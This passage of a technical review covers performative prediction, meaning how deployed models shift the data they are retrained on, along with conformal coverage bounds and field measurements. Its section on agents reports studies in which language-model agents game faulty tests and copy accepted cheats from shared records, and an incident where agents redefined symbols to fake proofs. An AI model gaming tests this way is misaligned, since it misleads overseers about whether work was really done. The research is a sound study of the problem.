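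More data on the same policies does not solve this. Suppose the bank tries forecasts of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2, and the results lie on a straight line. Defaults could still leap to 10 for any forecast between 0.54 and 0.56, perhaps because a newspaper's warning list has its cutoff there. The bank would have collected the same data with or without the leap, so no analysis of that data can tell whether the leap exists. Only knowledge of how people decide can make a leap implausible, and Farina and Perdomo's example of schools that help students below a threshold shows that such leaps occur.

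Testing policies at random gives weaker reassurance. If 300 randomly drawn policies produce no surprises, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all policies would. But retraining does not pick policies at random, and it may favor the ones that produce surprises.

### Error margins that survive the response

A developer who cannot be sure how people will respond can use conformal prediction to gauge how far to trust each forecast. It replaces a single forecast with a set of possible answers that should contain the true one, say, 90% of the time. The developer sets aside 99 past cases and scores each by how far the outcome was from the forecast. The 90th smallest score becomes the cutoff, and the set for a new case includes every answer that scores no higher. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its true answer is equally likely to have any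 rank from 1 to 100, so the set has a 90% chance of containing that answer.

Deploying a model can change the source of its data. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, therefore seek 90% coverage on the data produced by deploying a performatively stable model, since repeated retraining should end at such a model. They measure sensitivity by a constant L, where moving the model by a distance r can change the probability of any event by at most Lr.

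Suppose the developer stops retraining at a distance r from the stable model, deploys the result and sets the cutoff on fresh data. Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that coverage at the stable model is then at least 90% minus Lr. With L = 0.5 and r = 0.04, coverage is at least 88%.

Estimating the stable forecast to a given accuracy requires more data when L is high. If the average outcome is a + Lθ, where θ is the forecast, the stable forecast is a/(1 − L), so any error in estimating a is multiplied by 1/(1 − L). Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. With L = 0.9, the error is ten times as large, and offsetting that takes 100 times as much data. With L = 0.5, it takes four times as much.

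Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that when L reaches 1, no method can guarantee both the required coverage and a set that excludes anything. Their proof compares two worlds, one where the chance of an event is always, say, 0.001 higher than the forecast, up to a maximum of 0.999, and one where it is always 0.001 lower, down to a minimum of 0.001. Retraining pushes the forecast up to 0.999 in the first world and down to 0.001 in the second. The only set that has 90% coverage and still excludes something is therefore "it will happen" in the first world and "it will not happen" in the second. But at any given forecast, the event's chance differs between the two worlds by at most 0.2 percentage points, so a few hundred observations will rarely reveal which world the developer is in. With more data the developer could tell these two worlds apart, but there is always another pair that differs by even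 less.

This is a worst-case result, and a stable forecast can still be found in some environments with L above 1. For example, if the developer knows that the response is linear, Hardt's method can find the stable forecast from three deployments even when the slope is 1.5.

The value of L also depends on the units. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's lending example, L is the effect of a loan on repayment multiplied by the highest density of credit scores. If the effect is 0.2 and scores run from 0 to 1 with a highest density of 6, L is 1.2. If the same borrowers are scored from 0 to 100, the density is 0.06 and L is 0.012. The proof uses a probability as the forecast, which fixes the scale. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating L from pilot deployments and reducing it if it is 1 or more, but this advice makes sense only once the developer has fixed a comparable scale. Even then, a pilot that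 finds no problem doesn't establish that L is below 1.

### A gap in a proof

One of the paper's positive results does not follow from its assumptions. Mahrous and Di Pietro state that, for a finite list of models, retraining and then setting the cutoff on fresh data will approach the required coverage if L is below 1, there is enough data, and the loss meets a certain condition.

In one example, three models, A, B and C, each always predict their own letter, and the distance between any two models is 1. Whichever model is deployed, one letter is the outcome half the time and the other two are each the outcome a quarter of the time. The more frequent letter is B when A is deployed, A when B is deployed, and C when C is deployed. L is only 0.25, and the example meets the theorem's other conditions. C is the only stable model, but a learner that starts with A alternates between A and B and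 never reaches C.

Suppose the developer wants 70% coverage and the score treats C as the unusual outcome. The set {A, B} contains 75% of outcomes while A or B is in use, so the developer accepts it. When the stable model is in use, the set contains only 50% of outcomes.

The proof assumes without proof that retraining comes close to the stable model within a limited number of rounds. Lean would have required an argument for that step. The paper's other method avoids this problem by also assuming that ρ is below 1, the usual condition for retraining to converge.

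### What a simulation can confirm

Mahrous and Di Pietro tested their methods in simulation. In most tests, outcomes followed a bell curve centred on 0.3 + Lθ. The number of observations needed to bring coverage within 2 percentage points of the target rose from about 200 at L = 0 to about 1,300 at L = 0.7, according to the line they fitted. In the two-world example with L = 1, their method failed in every run with 5,000 or more observations, nearly always by returning a set that excluded nothing.

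They also simulated the method with the gap in its proof. It worked, but they used the bell-curve response, under which retraining does converge. Two rounds with models A, B and C would have exposed the problem. Simulations are good at finding such mistakes if they include cases where the theorem might fail. They can also show that a method needs far less data than its worst-case bound suggests, as Yin and colleagues' lending simulations did.

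Mahrous and Di Pietro also ran a semi-synthetic test, which combined real records from a public credit dataset with a formula that simulated how applicants manipulated their entries. As manipulation became easier, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction with a cutoff based on the old data fell well below 90%. The new method kept coverage close to 90% by giving wider ranges.

This shows that ignoring a response of that kind can lead to poor results and that the method can handle it. It provides no evidence that real applicants respond that way. If real applicants copied their neighbours, or reacted only when the bank crossed some threshold, the simulation would have produced the same numbers, because it would have used the same formula. Real incomes and debts make the starting data more realistic, but they don't make the response more realistic, and the response is the part in doubt.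 The participation curves in Raab and colleagues' tests and the readers in Krueger and colleagues' news service have the same limitation.

A more informative simulation would use a response that breaks the theorem's assumptions, for instance by adding a delay or a jump, to show how large a violation the method can tolerate. Testing the assumptions themselves requires either measurements from deployed systems or people who are free to behave differently from the model, such as the participants who moved a cursor in Chasnov and colleagues' experiments.

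| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written or computer-checked proof | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether any real system meets them |
| Certificate verified over a region | The modelled system is stable or safe there | Whether the equations are right, and what happens outside the region |
| Model checking of a game | What a player can guarantee in a finite game | Moves and players missing from the model |
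| Staggered or randomised deployment | How people responded to the policies tried | Jumps at untried policies |
| Conformal prediction with fresh data | Coverage for the model now deployed, while its data stay the same | Coverage after the next change, unless sensitivity is limited |
| Simulation with the theorem's own response | The method can work if people respond as assumed | Whether they do |

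## What has been measured in deployed systems and language-model agents?

Researchers have measured how people and programs respond to systems, both in deployment and in controlled experiments. These studies provide good evidence that environments respond to policies, but few measure the quantities that the theorems depend on.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil, such as test scores and family income, to predict the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It labelled the pupil's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high. The state advised schools to help high-risk pupils first, so a successful warning would prevent the outcome it predicted.

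In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system using the records of about 215,000 pupils. The risk labels sorted pupils well. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils.

To test whether the labels affected graduation, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils just above and just below a cutoff. These pupils have almost the same score but different labels, so a jump in the graduation rate at the cutoff would be an effect of the label.

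| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation rate | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. A second test checked whether adding the scores to the other facts about each pupil improved predictions of graduation, and it was also inconclusive.

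Even if the jump is real, its cause is unclear. Schools could respond to a high-risk label with tutoring, counselling or nothing, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded their responses. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to act on the warnings.

Farina and Perdomo cite this study as showing that the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff, which is more than the study concluded. They also write that pupils below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than pupils above it. The opposite is true across the state, so their claim could hold only for pupils very close to the cutoff.

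The scores also understated pupils' chances of graduating. For example, about 80% of white pupils with a score of about 0.35 graduated. Warnings that prevented dropouts would make the scores too low, but an effect of 5 points is far too small to explain a gap of 45 points.

The population's response can be gradual even when outcomes jump for individual pupils. About 6% of pupils were in the moderate band, which was roughly 0.06 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. If the state had moved the high-risk cutoff by 0.01, about 1% of pupils would have changed label. If this changed each of those pupils' chances of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, the statewide graduation rate would have changed by about 0.05 points. The response per unit of cutoff is therefore about 0.05 (0.0005 divided by 0.01), far below the limit of 1 in Mahrous and Di Pietro's theorem. This is a rough estimate for one kind of change,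 and it does not bound the response to every model.

The response is this gradual only because pupils' scores are spread out. Perdomo and colleagues propose a simpler system that uses only facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of pupils it rated most at risk, 68% graduated, compared with 61% for a model that also used facts about individuals. But the simpler system gives all pupils in a district the same score, so a tiny change to the system could move a whole district across the cutoff.

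Wisconsin retrained its models every year, but any effect of a warning took at least five years to influence later warnings. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on data from pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, because the state did not yet know whether later pupils would graduate.

### How a search engine moves clicks

People's response to search results is easier to measure because they click within seconds. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results before the page appeared. Over five months, the researchers collected 45,625 usable clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

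Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places cut its share by 27 percentage points. On pages with a shopping box, moving the top result down one place and showing ads and the box together cut its clicks by 66%.

The researchers used these figures to estimate performative power, the largest average change in people's outcomes that a platform could cause by choosing from a given set of actions. For these participants, Google's power over clicks on the top result was at least 27 percentage points. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) applied the same idea to an earlier observational study of search advertising, in which moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, a 21% increase.

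Performative power is useful in competition law. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service. Suppose a rival service gets 80% of its visitors through Google, 70% of those visitors arrive when the rival is among the top two results, and a layout change reduces those clicks by 53%. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the rival's traffic.

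The theorems about retraining depend instead on sensitivity, which is measured per unit of change in the model. If two results have nearly equal scores, a tiny change to the model can swap them, and the top one loses 19 percentage points of clicks, so the sensitivity for that search could be very high. The researchers could not measure it because they rearranged the page without changing Google's model.

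Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all the rankings in the experiment as close to performatively stable. In each one, the result shown first got the most clicks on average, so a search engine that simply put the most-clicked result first would tend to keep whichever of these orders it started with. The rankings were not equally good, because Google's usual top result drew more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there. This fits the theory, in which a stable model need not be optimal, but nobody retrained a search engine to test whether it would keep a worse order.

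The experiment also measured how people respond to a single rearranged page rather than to a lasting policy. The researchers assumed that rearranging the results of one search did not affect how people behaved in the next, and they kept the changes small so that people would not notice. If Google always put worse results first, people might stop trusting the top result or use another search engine. The trial of careful and aggressive driving styles also did not measure the response to a permanent change. The participants in the search experiment were people the researchers could reach personally or by email, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone.

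### Pricing programs and social media feeds

Competing pricing programs are an example of an environment made of other learners. Trivedi and colleagues cite 2020 work by Calvano and others in which such programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without explicitly communicating.

High prices can last without an agreement if undercutting sets off a price war. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a day at the high price. A seller who undercuts the other earns 16 on the first day, but then both each earn only 4 a day during a three-day price war. The seller who undercut earns 28 over the four days instead of 40.

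High prices alone do not test the theorems about no-regret learning, because such a test would also require measuring each program's regret.

Social media feeds may change people's attitudes as well as their clicks. Trivedi and colleagues cite work by Germano, Milli and others as evidence that feeds designed to maximise engagement increase polarisation. But polarisation could be a by-product of showing people what they already click on, so a rise would not show that a feed's algorithm had learned to cause it.

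### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 language-model agents, counting an agent again in each round it plays. Each agent had to write a program to pass a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Writing code just to pass the faulty test counted as cheating, and the instructions forbade it.

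In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record shows an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record shows an accepted cheat, then an audit reversing the acceptance | 68% |
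| An AI reviewer has judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Much of the difference between the first two rows came from telling teams in one sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

The 4% and 94% come from teams whose records built up naturally, so they may partly reflect differences between problems. If a problem is easy to cheat on, for example, a cheat is more likely to appear in the record, and other agents are more likely to cheat whatever the record contains. Vaid therefore also planted records and varied only the number of accepted cheats. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat and 96% when it contained one. The rate also rose for GPT-4.1 (9% to 86%) and GPT-5.6 Terra (17% to 58%). Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported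 the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

These results resemble the coordination game, in which a population can tip from one habit to another. Suppose each of 16 agents has a 4% chance of cheating in any round while the record is clean. If they act independently, the chance that at least one cheats in a given round is 1 − 0.96¹⁶, or 48%. If the system accepts that cheat, nearly all the others will probably follow in the next round. A large team would therefore struggle to keep its record clean, even though each agent seems fairly reliable on its own.

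An honest agent's warning in the team chat worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed an unlabelled cheat, and 82% cheated when the same cheat was marked as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% at the end when they posted warnings. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how much cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

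The effect can also carry over to a new task. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

The models' parameters never changed in these experiments. The agents responded to what they read, and the record kept earlier behaviour visible in the environment. Vaid measured how strongly agents respond to seeing one more cheat, which could help model how cheating spreads. This differs from the sensitivity in the retraining theorems, because Vaid did not measure how the agents' behaviour changes with a learner's policy. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The results therefore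 do not show how often cheating would start or spread in ordinary work.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports a similar case outside these experiments, in which one agent in a group working on mathematical proofs found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. A shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, so other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

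In one incident, agents appear to have picked up exploits from a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the agents would have been unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have encouraged behaviour that had already begun. Incidents like this are weaker evidence of contagion than controlled experiments.

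### How traits spread during training

Behaviours can also spread within a single model as it trains. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this with a replicator equation, the kind Raab and Liu used for borrowers who copy successful strategies. Here the competing strategies are the different ways one language model might answer. Training scores several answers to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above average, so a behaviour spreads if answers that show it tend to score well.

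The same reasoning predicts how fast the average reward R rises:

dR/dt = κησ_R

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the rewards for answers to the same prompt, and κη is a constant for how strongly each training batch changes the model. Suppose κη is 0.02 and each answer scores either 0 or 1. If half the answers succeed, σ_R is 0.5 and the average reward rises by 0.01 per batch. Once 90% succeed, σ_R is 0.3 and the rise slows to 0.006. If all answers score the same, training has no better answers to select, so the average reward stops rising.

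The developers estimated κη from a single training run, then used it to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. Using only measurements taken before training, they could also predict whether a given misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions.

This tests a dynamical equation on language models, but the equation takes the reward function as given. If users changed their ratings as the model changed, a behaviour that scored well at first might later score badly. The developers would then have to keep measuring the behaviour's advantage, or model how users respond.

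Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, also examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures behind these changes, and the researchers tested it on several training set-ups. Knowing these pressures could help developers stop a misaligned trait from spreading, but predicting what happens after deployment would also require a model of how the environment responds to the policy.

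### What no study here has tested on a live system

None of these studies repeatedly retrained a live system on data it had influenced to see whether it stabilized. They therefore do not test the predictions that retraining converges when ρ is below 1 or that a no-regret learner's past models form a stable mixture. Chasnov and colleagues tested predictions about equilibria on real people, but in a game designed for the purpose. Williams and colleagues' repeated retraining used simulated users.

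A direct test could mirror the proof of convergence. A developer would deploy different models in two similar towns, retrain each on its own town's data and check whether the models moved closer together. If ρ is 0.5, the distance between them should at least halve in each round, apart from random error.

Such a test would be difficult when the response is weak. Suppose Wisconsin had used high-risk cutoffs 0.1 apart in two groups of schools. If the response per unit of cutoff was 0.05, graduation rates would have differed by about half a percentage point. About 90% of pupils graduate, so an 80% chance of detecting this difference would require roughly 56,000 pupils in each group, but the state has only about 65,000 in each grade. In the next round the difference would shrink to 0.025 points, and detecting it would take 400 times as many pupils. Responses to search rankings are much stronger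 and quicker to measure, but outside researchers cannot retrain Google's ranking.
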